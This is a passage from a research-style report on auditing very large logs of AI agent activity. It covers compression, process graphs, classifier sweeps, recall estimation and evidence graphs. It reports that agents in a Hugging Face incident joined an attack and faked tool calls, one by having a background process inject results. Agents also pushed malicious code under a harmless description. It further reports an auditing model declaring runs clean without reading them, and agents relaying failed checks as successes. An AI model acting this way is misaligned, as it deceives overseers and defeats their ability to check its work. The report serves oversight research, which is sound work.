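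The token savings are large in all three cases, but the gains in pass rate are small, at two to seven extra tasks on the set of 168. VCC was ahead in all six comparisons, but these are less independent than they look, because each pair of models used the same memory file for both sets and ran each set only once. On the hardest tasks in the larger set, Haiku did slightly worse with VCC (50.3%) than with raw logs (53.8%). Zhang and Agrawala suggest that the complete log may supply useful local details in such cases.

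The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn what it needs from a much shorter log. It is weaker evidence that a shorter log is enough for an audit, because the reflector could miss half the calls and still give useful advice, whereas missing one call can make an audit fail. The experiment did not use the adaptive view, which is probably the most useful of the three views for an auditor with a specific question.

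### Merging many runs into one model

At best, VCC shortened transcripts to a third of their length, which would still have left the Hugging Face investigators with the equivalent of more than 400 full transcripts. Process discovery avoids this by combining many runs into a single diagram. Companies have long used it to learn from their records how they actually handle invoices or insurance claims. Wang and colleagues include studies that apply it to agents.

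Its simplest output is a directly-follows graph, built from a list of runs with each run's calls in order. Software draws one node for each kind of call, adds an arrow from one call to another if the second ever came right after the first, and labels the arrow with the number of times this happened. The graph can be small even if the log is huge, because its size depends on the number of kinds of call, not the number of runs.

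The following two logs contain two runs each. The only difference is that the endings have changed places.

| | One run | The other run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log 1 | read secret, run script, upload | read docs, run script, save locally |
| Log 2 | read secret, run script, save locally | read docs, run script, upload |

Both logs produce the same four arrows, each with a count of one:

- read secret → run script
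- read docs → run script
- run script → upload
- run script → save locally

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any run uploaded something after reading the secret. The answer is yes for Log 1 and no for Log 2, but no analysis of the graphs can show this because the two graphs are identical. All the runs pass through "run script", and the graph does not record which steps before and after it belong to the same run.

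The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of runs. If ten runs each read a different file, ran the same script and ended with a different action, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match the files with the endings. All of them give the same graph, so an auditor can't tell from the graph which one happened.

Analysts usually lose more information when they simplify the diagram. A graph of a thousand runs can have too many arrows to read, so process discovery tools often let the user hide the rare ones. If one run in a thousand uploaded a secret, hiding every arrow that appears in fewer than 1% of runs would remove the upload from the graph. Someone studying how agents usually work would lose little, but an auditor is often looking for such rare events.

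A directly-follows graph also requires a complete order of calls, which multi-agent logs often lack. If an analyst merged the three transcripts in the planner example by timestamp, clock errors could determine whether the graph had an arrow from A's write to B's read. Building a separate graph from each transcript avoids false arrows caused by clock errors but leaves out the interaction between the agents.

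### Choosing what a state remembers

Finite-state abstraction is a more flexible way to merge runs. It describes each run as a path through a set of states and merges the runs wherever they reach the same state. The result depends on what the analyst includes in a state. If a state includes only the last call, the model has the same weakness as the directly-follows graph.

If a state is the last two calls, "read secret, run script" and "read docs, run script" are different states, and the model distinguishes Log 1 from Log 2. But if every run also called "run tests" after the script, the last two calls before each ending would be the same in every run, and the model could no longer distinguish the logs. To connect a read with an upload when m other calls lie between them, a state has to include at least the last m + 1 calls, so a gap of 200 calls requires states of at least 201. With 20 tools,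 there are 3.2 million possible sequences of just five calls, so long before states reached 201 calls, nearly every run would have its own path and the model would no longer compress anything.

A much smaller model defines a state as the last call plus a yes-or-no entry for whether the run has read the secret. This at most doubles the number of states and connects the read to the upload, however many calls separate them. Like monitoring, it only answers questions that someone thought of before making the model. But an auditor who still has the transcripts can make another model for each new question with little computing power, so keeping the transcripts is more important than choosing the best model at the start.

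### Merging runs by what they used and produced

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, merge runs in a way that preserves more of the connections. Their prototype, AgentTrails, starts from ordinary logs and needs no special recording while the agents run. It has four main steps:

1. Build a provenance graph for each run. If a call's arguments contain a file name, web address or identifier from an earlier result, AgentTrails links the two.
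2. Describe each call in an activity capsule, which covers the tool, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original sources it goes back to.
3. Compare the capsules and put similar calls from different runs in the same cluster.
4. Turn each cluster into a single node, and combine the links between the same two clusters into one.

The similarity of two capsules κ_i and κ_j is a weighted sum:

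S(κ_i, κ_j) = Σ_m w_m s_m(κ_i, κ_j)

Each s_m compares one feature, such as the tool's name, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w_m add up to 1.

Wu and colleagues call the result a joined quotient graph, after the mathematical term for what remains when similar items count as one. Each node and link lists the runs that contain it and how often it occurs in each. If AgentTrails has found the links, these lists are enough to tell the two logs apart. The link from the secret to the script and the link from the script to the upload belong to the same run in Log 1 but to different runs in Log 2.

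The lists of runs no longer help if everything happens in one run. Suppose an agent reads the secret, runs the script and saves the result, then reads the docs, runs the script again and uploads the result. If AgentTrails puts both script calls in one cluster, every link lists the same run, and the joined graph is the same as if the agent had uploaded the result from the secret.

Whether the two calls are merged depends on the weights and the merging threshold. Suppose each of five features has a weight of 0.2, and the two calls match fully on the tool and on the structure of their inputs and outputs but on nothing else. Their similarity is then 0.4, so a rule that merges calls above 0.3 would lose the answer. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would keep the calls separate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a principled way to set the weights. The auditor can at least open the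 graph of the single run, where the two calls are not merged.

So far, small demonstrations have shown how AgentTrails can be useful. In one, Wu and colleagues joined an agent's three best-scoring runs on a genetics task into one graph, which showed that the best run had gone almost directly from the data to the result, while the other two had made detours. In another, the graph of a physics calculation showed that several independent quantities fed into one constant, which two later steps used. This structure was hard to see in the log, which listed the same calls in chronological order.

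Those comparisons cover only a few runs on one well-defined task. Nobody has yet measured how AgentTrails performs on very long logs or on large collections of them. The researchers have marked the 234 true dependencies in ten runs by hand and describe their preliminary results as promising, but the full evaluation is still under way. A missed link matters more in a joined graph than in a single log because the reader no longer sees the two calls next to each other and is less likely to notice that they belong together.

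### Summaries at several levels

Patterns and graphs can show that an agent ran a script forty times, but a reader usually wants to know what the agent was trying to do. Language models can write summaries that explain this, but their statements need checking. They also have to choose how much detail to include, so their summaries leave information out even if every sentence is correct.

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer three levels of detail in *DiLLS* rather than choosing one. They first interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, and all eight found it mentally taxing to get an overview from logs. Some took notes to reconstruct the agents' plans. One often had to check by hand whether the agents had followed their plans, because the log did not record this.

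The levels come from Activity Theory, a framework for describing human work. In the planner example, the activity might be producing a report, one action might be preparing the data, and the write to data.csv would be an operation within that action. DiLLS presents the activity as a table of plans, each with its actions, their status and the agents involved. Clicking on part of an action's progress opens a list of its operations with short descriptions and results, and clicking on an operation opens its original log entry.

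Much of the information in the table comes from the agents themselves. DiLLS prompts the system to report whether it is making progress, why a plan failed and what it intends to change. This is sensible for a developer whose agents are confused, because their reports can reveal the confusion. An auditor who suspects that an agent has hidden something should treat the same reports as unverified claims. If an agent reports that it completed an action, the auditor still needs to check the operations.

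DiLLS also assumes that one agent, the orchestrator, plans the task and directs the others. The agents on the Hugging Face message board had an influential coordinator, but many worked on their own projects or took assignments from each other, so it is unclear whose plans the table would list.

Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 developers of multi-agent systems. Each developer looked for faults in runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The developers used both DiLLS and a simpler version that showed the log in chronological order. With DiLLS, they identified significantly more potential errors and reported less mental effort. This is good evidence that layered summaries help people find things to investigate. However, identifying more potential errors does not necessarily mean reaching more correct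 conclusions, and a log of one task is much smaller than the records of hundreds of agents.

### Clusters and categories

An auditor may want a summary of a large collection of transcripts. Clustering produces one without anyone choosing categories in advance. Typically, a language model writes a short description of each transcript, and another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the descriptions with similar numbers, and a language model names the groups. The output is a list of group names and sizes, perhaps with a few examples from each group.

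This suits an audit whose questions are still open, but it can bury rare behaviour. Suppose a cluster called "fixing failed tests" has 400 transcripts, and in two of them the agent also copied a password. If the auditor reads ten at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two is

1 − (390 × 389) ÷ (400 × 399) ≈ 5%

Reading 50 transcripts raises the chance to only about 23%. The password may also have been lost earlier, because a one-paragraph description of 500 calls can easily omit one. Clustering individual calls instead of whole transcripts reduces this problem but gives the auditor far more groups to review.

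Predefined categories are easier to count and compare. To chart what the agents had worked on, Wijk and colleagues asked an analysis agent to turn their rough notes into a list of workstreams and refine it using their reconstructed messages. The agent produced 56 subcategories. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to one of them based on the surrounding transcript. The investigators did this at the last minute and could not check exactly which part of the transcript the model had received.

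When they combined the 56 subcategories into broader groups, they found that the classifier was very unreliable at distinguishing tampering with transcripts from directly tricking or tampering with the scorer, so they merged those two groups.

Merging two groups can make their total correct, although the individual labels stay wrong. Suppose 600 messages are about transcripts and 400 are about the scorer, and the classifier puts 30% of each in the wrong group. It would then count 540 messages about transcripts and 460 about the scorer, making a clear difference look like a nearly even split. The merged total of 1,000 would still be correct, as long as the classifier rarely confuses these messages with anything else.

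The distinction they gave up mattered because one of the investigation's seven questions was whether agents had tried to hide their actions, and altering a transcript is much closer to concealment than attacking a scorer is. The merged category therefore can't show how much of the board's traffic concerned concealment. The investigators could still address the question because they had run a separate sweep for transcript tampering, and following up on it led them to at least 96 cases of faked tool calls. Reporting a coarse category and answering the finer question from the original records was better than publishing two numbers they didn't trust.

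### Which questions survive

These cases suggest a test for any compressed log, whether a program or a language model compressed it. An auditor checks which audit questions have the same answer before and after compression, and whether a reader can trace each statement back to a record.

The first part has an exact form. Let C(L) be the compressed version of a log L, and let q(L) be the answer to an audit question. The compression preserves the question if, for any two logs L₁ and L₂,

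C(L₁) = C(L₂) implies q(L₁) = q(L₂)

A compression is safe for a question only if logs that look the same after compression have the same answer. One pair of logs that breaks this rule shows that the compression is unsafe for that question. Log 1 and Log 2 are such a pair, because they have the same directly-follows graph but different answers to the question about uploads.

An auditor can test whether compression loses the answer to a question without knowing what happened in the original runs. They copy the log, make one change that would alter the answer, such as swapping the endings of two runs, and compress both versions. If the outputs are the same, the compressed log can't be used to answer that question. Language models may word a summary differently each time, so the auditor should compare the answers a reader would draw from the summaries and repeat the comparison a few times. Getting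 different answers for several such changes does not prove that the compression is safe.

The table applies this part of the test to the questions an auditor asks about tool calls.

| Question | "Read, (edit, test) × 3" | VCC's UI view | Directly-follows graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which calls did the agents make? | kinds and numbers | yes, except calls to some internal tools | kinds and numbers |
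| In what order? | yes, within the run | yes, within the transcript | only which call came right after which |
| On what data? | no | file names, with contents through the pointers | no |
| On whose authority? | no | the user's requests, but not the harness's instructions | no |
| With what effect? | no | only through the pointers | no |

An audit needs to compare answers from before and after compression and also follow the summary's pointers back to the log records. Following the pointers reveals false statements in the summary, but the comparison is needed to reveal omissions, such as an upload that the summary leaves out and so has no pointer to.

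Current methods fall short on both, according to three findings in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Finding 4 is that different levels of description are rarely linked. VCC links its views to its own full view, and other tools link graph nodes to the spans behind them. But if an auditor has a one-line view, a written summary and a graph of the same run, nothing indicates which line, sentence and node refer to the same call. Nearly every tool call already has an identifier that all three could include, which would solve most of the problem.

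Finding 5 is that, as with parent links, records in the same format can differ in meaning. Compression software may therefore merge records that an auditor would want to keep separate. One harness might log an "edit" when it changes a file, and another when an agent proposes a change that a person still has to approve. After conversion to a common format, "edit × 40" could include changes that nobody made. An auditor can catch this by running the swap test across systems, replacing a completed edit with a proposed one and checking whether the compressed log changes.

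Methods that add meaning to a log may not give the same result twice (Finding 6). Step boundaries, labels and reconstructed reasons can depend on the model, its settings or the annotator. Linking each label to its evidence does not solve this, because the same evidence can support several reasonable divisions. If one analysis divides a board's messages into 56 workstreams and another into 40, they may give different figures for how much of the traffic concerned an attack. Running the whole analysis twice, including the step that creates the categories, would show which figures are stable enough to report.

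Wang and colleagues also warn that reducing a log too early can remove evidence that later proves decisive. They propose starting with a small part of the evidence and restoring the excluded records when a new observation contradicts the current explanation. The investigators found the faked tool calls in roughly this way, by returning to the transcripts after an earlier search. They could not have done so if the operator had kept only the results of that search.

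## Using language models to read logs, and checking their work

A language model ran the search for deception that missed the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face case. A model that reads logs can also make the opposite mistake and flag something harmless. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the model flags. An auditor can estimate precision by reading the flagged items. Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed problems are somewhere in the unflagged part of the log, which nobody has read.

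### How a classifier sweep works

Wijk and colleagues ran their twelve classifier sweeps with GPT-5.6 Sol. They developed eight on their second visit and added four on the third. Each sweep covered every context window of every transcript:

1. The investigators describe one behaviour, such as trying to warn humans about other agents.
2. The model reads one context window and lists the entries that are most relevant to this behaviour. The list can be empty.
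3. For each entry, the model explains what is happening, adds a subcategory if one applies, and gives an importance score from 1 to 5 with a justification. The investigators wrote the scoring guide with help from AI.
4. An analysis agent reads the highest-scoring entries from the whole sweep and a random sample that includes some from each subcategory.
5. The agent looks up the surrounding parts of some transcripts, and sometimes has a subagent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
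6. The agent writes a document on how common and how important the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples.

One agent in the attack reasoned that it could report some exposed credentials, but that doing so was not its task. The table shows how a sweep might list this entry, with an invented explanation, label, score and justification.

| Field | Possible output |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation | The agent has found exposed credentials and briefly considers reporting them. |
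| Subcategory | considered, not attempted |
| Importance | 3 |
| Justification | The agent recognises the problem but takes no action. |

The analysis agent will probably never see an entry that the model leaves off its list, and it will see a low-scoring entry only if the random sample includes it. The investigators then read a document that one model run wrote about entries that many other runs selected.

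The sweeps gave very different kinds of result.

| Behaviour | What the sweep found |
| --- | --- |
| Taking part in the attack | roughly 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main message board | several other places, in Artifactory and elsewhere |
| Helping other agents without a clear benefit to the agent's own task | many examples |
| Deceiving humans | some examples, such as harmless descriptions of malicious code changes |
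| Manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer | no evidence |
| Warning humans about other agents | 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real |

The results also depend on how the instructions define the behaviour. A sweep for transcript tampering found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in it. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures could be right, so a percentage from a sweep is hard to interpret without the instructions that produced it.

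### Errors in the Hugging Face analysis

Some analysis agents made mistakes about the data itself. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up.

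The sweep for transcript tampering led to the 96 known cases of faked tool calls but missed several others. One was by PHASEONE10841, the founder of the message board. This agent started a background process that watched for a trigger word, then ran a command containing that word, and the text "INJECTED10841" appeared at the start of the result. Wijk and colleagues think the sweep missed such cases mostly because the faking is complex and happens in background processes, which makes it hard for the model to follow. Reading one context window at a time probably makes this harder, because the call that starts a process and the result it alters can be in different windows.

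The sweep for agents that warned humans had a precision between 30% and 60%. This did little harm because there were only ten hits, which a person can read in an afternoon. The investigators concluded that agents very rarely considered alerting anyone, and never acted on the idea when they did. That conclusion depends on the sweep's recall, which reading the ten hits cannot establish. It is still plausible, because a model able to spot such thoughts would have had to miss a great many of them for the behaviour to be common.

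GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, describing it as "CI network diagnostics". The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent running the same model to review the case, and it made the account worse by suggesting that the first agent might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that the attacker had approval from the message board and might have had the repository owner's approval too. But the board's members were mostly attackers themselves, so their approval did not excuse the behaviour.

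GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reading the logs, was itself under investigation because it had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading their transcripts might have made it more likely to cover for them. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. Carelessness is enough to explain the errors they describe. Checking the model's claims against the log can expose both lies and mistakes, so an auditor doesn't have to determine the model's motives.

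The investigators initially had trouble with the safety filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI then gave them access without the filters, and they describe this access as crucial for their work. An auditor of a security incident should count the windows that a model refuses to read, since otherwise a refusal can look the same as a window with nothing to report.

Changing the prompts helped somewhat with these errors. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. But nobody had enough time to read this log, so they consider the investigation infeasible without AI. They state in several places that a claim comes from an analysis agent, which helps readers decide how much to trust it.

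### Benchmarks for finding failures

Researchers can measure how accurately a model reads logs by testing it on benchmarks in which people have already marked the errors. They can't do this with the Hugging Face transcripts because nobody knows the correct answers.

Two benchmarks from 2025 are the usual starting points. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. For each run, a model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive error step, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest critical error that caused the failure. In the original tests, the best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of runs, but the best method for naming the exact step was right in only 14.2%. TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has longer traces in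 which people marked the faulty spans. The best model in its original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Newer results are better but uneven. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives scores for seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts an answer as correct if it names the true step or one of the three steps before it. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) introduces a method that evaluates each span separately, and tests it on TRAIL. Its scores in the table are for joint accuracy, which requires getting both the location and the type of error right.

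| Test | Source | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, automatically generated agent teams | *TRAJDEBUG* | 54.0–73.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built agent system | *TRAJDEBUG* | 20.7–32.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, difficult programming tasks | *TRAJDEBUG* | 12.8–25.6% |
| TRAIL, research questions | *Holistic Evaluation* | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, programming tasks | *Holistic Evaluation* | 63.8% |

The Who&When scores are not directly comparable with the original 14.2%, because the newer test accepts near misses. Even with this allowance, none of the seven models found the error in more than a third of the runs from the hand-built system. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current models may score higher.

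The TRAIL results suggest that dividing up the work matters a great deal. A competing method fell from 23.9% on the research questions to 5.1% on the programming tasks, which have longer traces, while the span-by-span method scored about the same on both. This supports having a sweep read one window at a time. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the results may not apply to errors that only become visible when a reader compares distant spans.

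A language model can also do worse than a simple baseline at locating errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 143 TRAIL traces, giving it the name, status and attributes of each step. The model never identified the exact error step, while a rule that always picked the middle of the trace was right 10% of the time on the research questions and 3% on the programming tasks. The model did land within two steps of the error 18% of the time, which could be mistaken for skill without the baseline comparison.

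Accuracy also depends on where the error occurs. In tests of a tool for coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) found accuracy of 19 to 26% when the decisive error came in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54 to 57% when it came near the middle. After an early mistake in the plan, every later step follows from the same wrong assumption, so there is no visible change from correct to incorrect work. Audits often look for such early causes.

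*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives much better evidence of the cause than an expert's judgment after the fact, but the data can reveal where the error was inserted. To test models fairly, *BLADE* (2026) removed metadata that showed the locations of the inserted errors. Some runs also have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

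In most of these tests, the model is told that a run failed and has to find where. An auditor often doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and the behaviour in question may not count as a failure under the benchmark's definition. For example, the agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers succeeded at what it was trying to do.

### EAIR and short traces

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested whether a model could tell if a run contained any harmful interaction between agents, which is closer to an auditor's question. For example, several customer-service agents might each pay a customer an amount within their own limit but together exceed the company's limit. The auditing agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, has to identify where the agents interacted, trace how the problem spread and describe the resulting harm. For each finding, it has to cite steps in the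 log and quote them word for word. A program then checks that every cited step exists and contains the quote.

In one test, this agent audited 100 runs from simulated companies. The target failure had occurred in 44 of them, and the agent reported a problem in all 44. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as 92%, which is still a strong result.

The agent also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the target failure. Some of these reports may have been correct, because a run could contain a different failure. In one run, an assistant falsely told an employee that the personnel department had confirmed a colleague's move to another team. A second model, GPT-5 mini, judged all 37 findings from these runs to be supported by their evidence. But people examined only four of the findings in detail, chosen for their clear evidence, so the false alarm rate is uncertain.

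With a short free-text prompt instead of the structured report, the same model still reported a problem in all 44 runs with the target failure, but its findings were harder to check. The citations resolved to recorded steps for 80 of 81 findings with the structured report and for only 42 of 87 without it, partly because a program checked the structured reports before the agent submitted them. Structured reports are still worth requiring, because they removed much of the work of finding the evidence without reducing the number of target failures found.

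Ma and colleagues then ran the agent on 100 traces that other researchers had collected from seven agent frameworks. The traces ranged from 2 to 515 steps, with a median of 15. The agent reported one finding in each of 29 traces and none in the other 71. All 95 pieces of evidence it cited resolved correctly. In a common pattern, one agent passed on an uncertain result and the next treated it as fact. In seven of the findings, all from one coding system, an agent recorded or relayed a failed, blocked or unfinished check as a success.

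This second test shows that the method can handle logs in different formats. Ma and colleagues did not compare the findings with the traces' labels, so the test does not show how accurate the findings are or how many of the 71 traces without a finding contained a failure.

A 15-step trace also avoids most of the difficulties of a log with millions of tokens. The model can usually read the whole trace at once, so it doesn't have to search for the relevant part or remember something from a much earlier window. The results therefore give some indication of how well a model would judge one window of a long transcript that contained all the evidence, but much less of how well it would judge an agent that starts a background process in one window and benefits from it many windows later.

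Small error rates also add up over a long log. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and each error is independent of the others. In a transcript with 100 harmless windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Long logs can help with recall, though, when a behaviour recurs. If an agent shows a behaviour in ten windows and the model has an independent 50% chance of detecting it in each, the model will miss that agent only about once in a thousand times. The sweep was therefore more likely to miss an agent that once thought about warning a human, which may have shown up in only one window, than an agent that took part in the attack for hours.

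### Rare events and false alarms

Even a classifier that seems accurate produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a log contains 1 million tool calls, of which 100 are relevant to the audit. A classifier that catches 90% of the relevant calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 relevant calls and 9,999 irrelevant ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags will be correct.

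- True hits: 100 × 90% = 90
- False hits: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
- Precision: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

An auditor would have to read about 112 flagged calls to find each relevant one. At two minutes per call, reading all 10,089 would take 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. For half the flagged calls to be relevant at the same recall, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 irrelevant calls.

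The same classifier would work very well for a common behaviour. If 700 of 1,300 transcripts showed agents taking part in an attack, it would flag 630 of them and only six of the other 600, a precision of 99%. A model's precision in one sweep is therefore not reliable evidence of its precision in another.

One remedy is to read the flagged calls again with more context. If this second reading also kept 90% of the real calls and only 1% of the false ones, 81 real and about 100 false calls would remain. Precision would rise to about 45%, and recall would fall to 81%. This assumes the two readings' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if the same model does both. The two accounts of the malicious code change show how the same misunderstanding can remain after a review.

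An auditor can also reduce the reading by starting with the calls that have an importance score of 5. This works if the model correctly interprets the calls it flags, but it doesn't help find calls the model failed to flag.

### Estimating what a sweep missed

To estimate recall, somebody has to look at records the model did not flag. The simplest method is to have a person check a random sample of these records without relying on the model's explanations.

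A sample with no missed cases still leaves some room for error. If a share p of the unflagged records contains a miss, the chance that n random records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if an auditor checks 300 records and finds no misses, the miss rate is probably below about 1%.

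This is much less reassuring in the example with a million calls, where the classifier left 989,911 calls unflagged and 1% of those is about 9,900. The auditor could check 300 of them, find no misses, and still be unable to rule out thousands, although there are only ten. To rule out ten or more misses with the same confidence, they would have to check over 250,000 calls. Random sampling is therefore a good way to show that a sweep has not missed something common, but it is nearly useless when the misses are this rare.

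An auditor looking for rare events can sample more heavily where misses are likely. They might search the unflagged calls for any mention of a password file and find 3,000. If they read a random sample of 300 of these and find no misses, the whole group probably contains no more than about 30. That sample doesn't cover calls that never mention the file, so the auditor would still want a smaller sample from the rest.

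The sampled records also need to be spread across many runs. Calls in the same transcript often resemble each other, so 300 calls from three transcripts are much weaker evidence than one call from each of 300 transcripts. The rule also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, which is optimistic for records as hard to read as those on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues give no estimate of recall for their twelve sweeps. They read some randomly selected parts of transcripts, and they warn that the number of agents that faked tool calls is probably somewhat higher than the sweep found. The lack of a recall estimate is understandable given their six days on site, but it makes their negative findings, such as the absence of subtler faking, weaker than their positive ones.

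### Planted cases

An auditor can also measure recall by planting known examples of the behaviour in a copy of the log, running the sweep, and counting how many the model flags. If it flags 45 of 50, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. This takes far less reading than searching at random for rare misses, because the auditor already knows where the planted examples are.

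The estimate applies only to cases like the planted ones. An auditor who has never thought of an agent replacing the process that runs its commands will not plant an example of it. Planted cases are also likely to be too obvious, especially if someone writes a few sentences and inserts them into an unrelated transcript. It would be better to adapt real cases from other logs, changing the names and making later entries consistent with the planted actions. Experience in *BLADE* suggests also checking that nothing else in the file marks the planted cases as insertions.

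Investigators sometimes come across cases that they can use to test a sweep. Wijk and colleagues knew from another part of their analysis that PHASEONE10841 had faked a tool call, so the sweep's failure to flag it was direct evidence of imperfect recall. An auditor could collect all the cases that people find by chance and check whether each new sweep flags them. These cases can also be unrepresentative, but they weren't written as tests.

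### A second model from another developer

A model from a different developer is less likely to miss the same things as the first model, or to protect it. Ma and colleagues repeated their audit of the 100 simulated runs with three such models, using the same instructions and tools.

| Auditing model | Target failures, of 44 | Same verdict as GPT-5.6 Sol, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | – |
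| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 86 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 | 49 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed on only seven runs, so a person could have started with those. Adding a second model does not automatically help, however. Grok 4.20 Reasoning reported nothing in 72 runs because it started commands to inspect the log, waited less than a second, and declared the run clean before the output arrived. This was visible in its tool calls, but its reports mostly had the correct format, so an auditor who looked only at the reports could have thought it had read the logs carefully. The analysis agent's tool calls therefore need an audit too, at least to confirm that it opened the files.

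If two models make independent errors, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 80 real cases and the other finds 70, with 56 in common. The second model found 70% of the first model's cases, so its recall is probably about 70%, and the total is about 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100. Together they found 94, which suggests that both missed about six. In practice, the same cases will probably be hard for both models, so their errors won't be independent and the estimate will be too low.

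Wijk and colleagues could not easily use this option. OpenAI provided the credits for its own model, and it would presumably have been reluctant to send the transcripts, which contained confidential information, to a competitor. A second model could still help by rereading only the flagged entries and a random sample of the other windows. If its weights are public, it could perhaps run on the investigated company's own computers.

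### Linking claims to evidence

The sampling methods estimate how often a model is wrong across a whole sweep, but a reader of an audit report also wants to know whether a particular claim is true. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that claims from log analysis need matching evidence, clear criteria and a validation procedure.

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present a system that lets a reader trace a claim back to the records behind it. The system runs alongside an agent's session and builds a three-layer graph. They tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

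The lowest layer consists of trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. LEDGER saves a copy of the original transcript and uses ordinary software to divide it into these records. The software marks missing or unfamiliar rows instead of skipping them, so the log shows where the record has gaps.

The middle layer groups trace records into evidence nodes. For example, a tool call and its result become one node. Files, plots, tables and other objects that a reviewer can open have their own "artifact nodes". In the top layer, workflow nodes group these nodes into phases, such as planning, inspecting, carrying out the work, validating it and making a claim.

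Six types of link connect the nodes. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the planner example, although Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on single-agent sessions.

| Link | Meaning | Planner example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| frames | a requirement or plan sets the context for a step | P's instructions frame B's work |
| uses | a step takes something as input | b2 uses data.csv |
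| produces | a step creates or changes something | b3 produces the report |
| informs | a result shapes a later step | what b2 read informs b3 |
| checked_by | a validation step checks a result | the tests in b4 check the report |
| supports | evidence justifies a claim | the report supports what P submits at p4 |

A reviewer can start at a claim, follow its "supports" links to the evidence, and open the original command or file. If a result has no link to a check, the reviewer knows to look at it more closely.

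In the first of two examples, an agent cleaned hourly air-quality measurements and reported how pollution typically changed over the day. Its first script failed because an optional software package was not installed. The agent changed the script, ran it again and checked the output. In LEDGER's graph, a reviewer can trace the final claim to the report, tables and plot, and from there to the failed run, the repair and the successful run. A table of missing values appears next to the results, so the reviewer can also judge whether the data were good enough to support the claim.

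In the other example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function had to find a shortest path that visits given points in a given order. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing points only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard, wrote another test and ran the tests again. The finished code doesn't show this history, and the agent's final message mentioned only one passing test run. The graph separates the two stages, so a reviewer can see that the first tests covered the order of the points and the later one covered the safeguard.

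These examples show why a link to evidence is more useful than a general assurance that the tests passed. However, Kim and colleagues do not measure how often the links are right or whether reviewers find more errors with them. A language model groups the records in the upper two layers and draws the links. It could draw a "supports" link from a test to a claim that the test never checked, and the reviewer would have to open the test to find out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and treat it as an aid to reading the records.

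A program can check that a link leads to a real record, as in EAIR, but this doesn't show that the record supports the claim. With the malicious code change, an analysis agent could have quoted the description "CI network diagnostics" exactly, cited the right entry, and still concluded that the change was harmless. Ma and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the cited steps establish the violation. This judgment is the best use of a human reviewer's time, and good links make it faster by leading straight to the relevant entries.

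Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the model's links with recorded ones wherever possible, for example by having software track which files each command reads and writes. For the links that still need a model, they propose building the graph several times from the same session and checking whether the same nodes, links and paths to each claim appear each time. A link that appears in only some of the graphs would be an obvious one for a person to check first.

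## What existing tools do and do not cover

LEDGER, VCC and AgentTrails all come from research papers. An investigator who had to start an audit right away would probably look for an established product first. Most established products are for developers who are fixing an application, or evaluators who want to know why a model did badly on a test.

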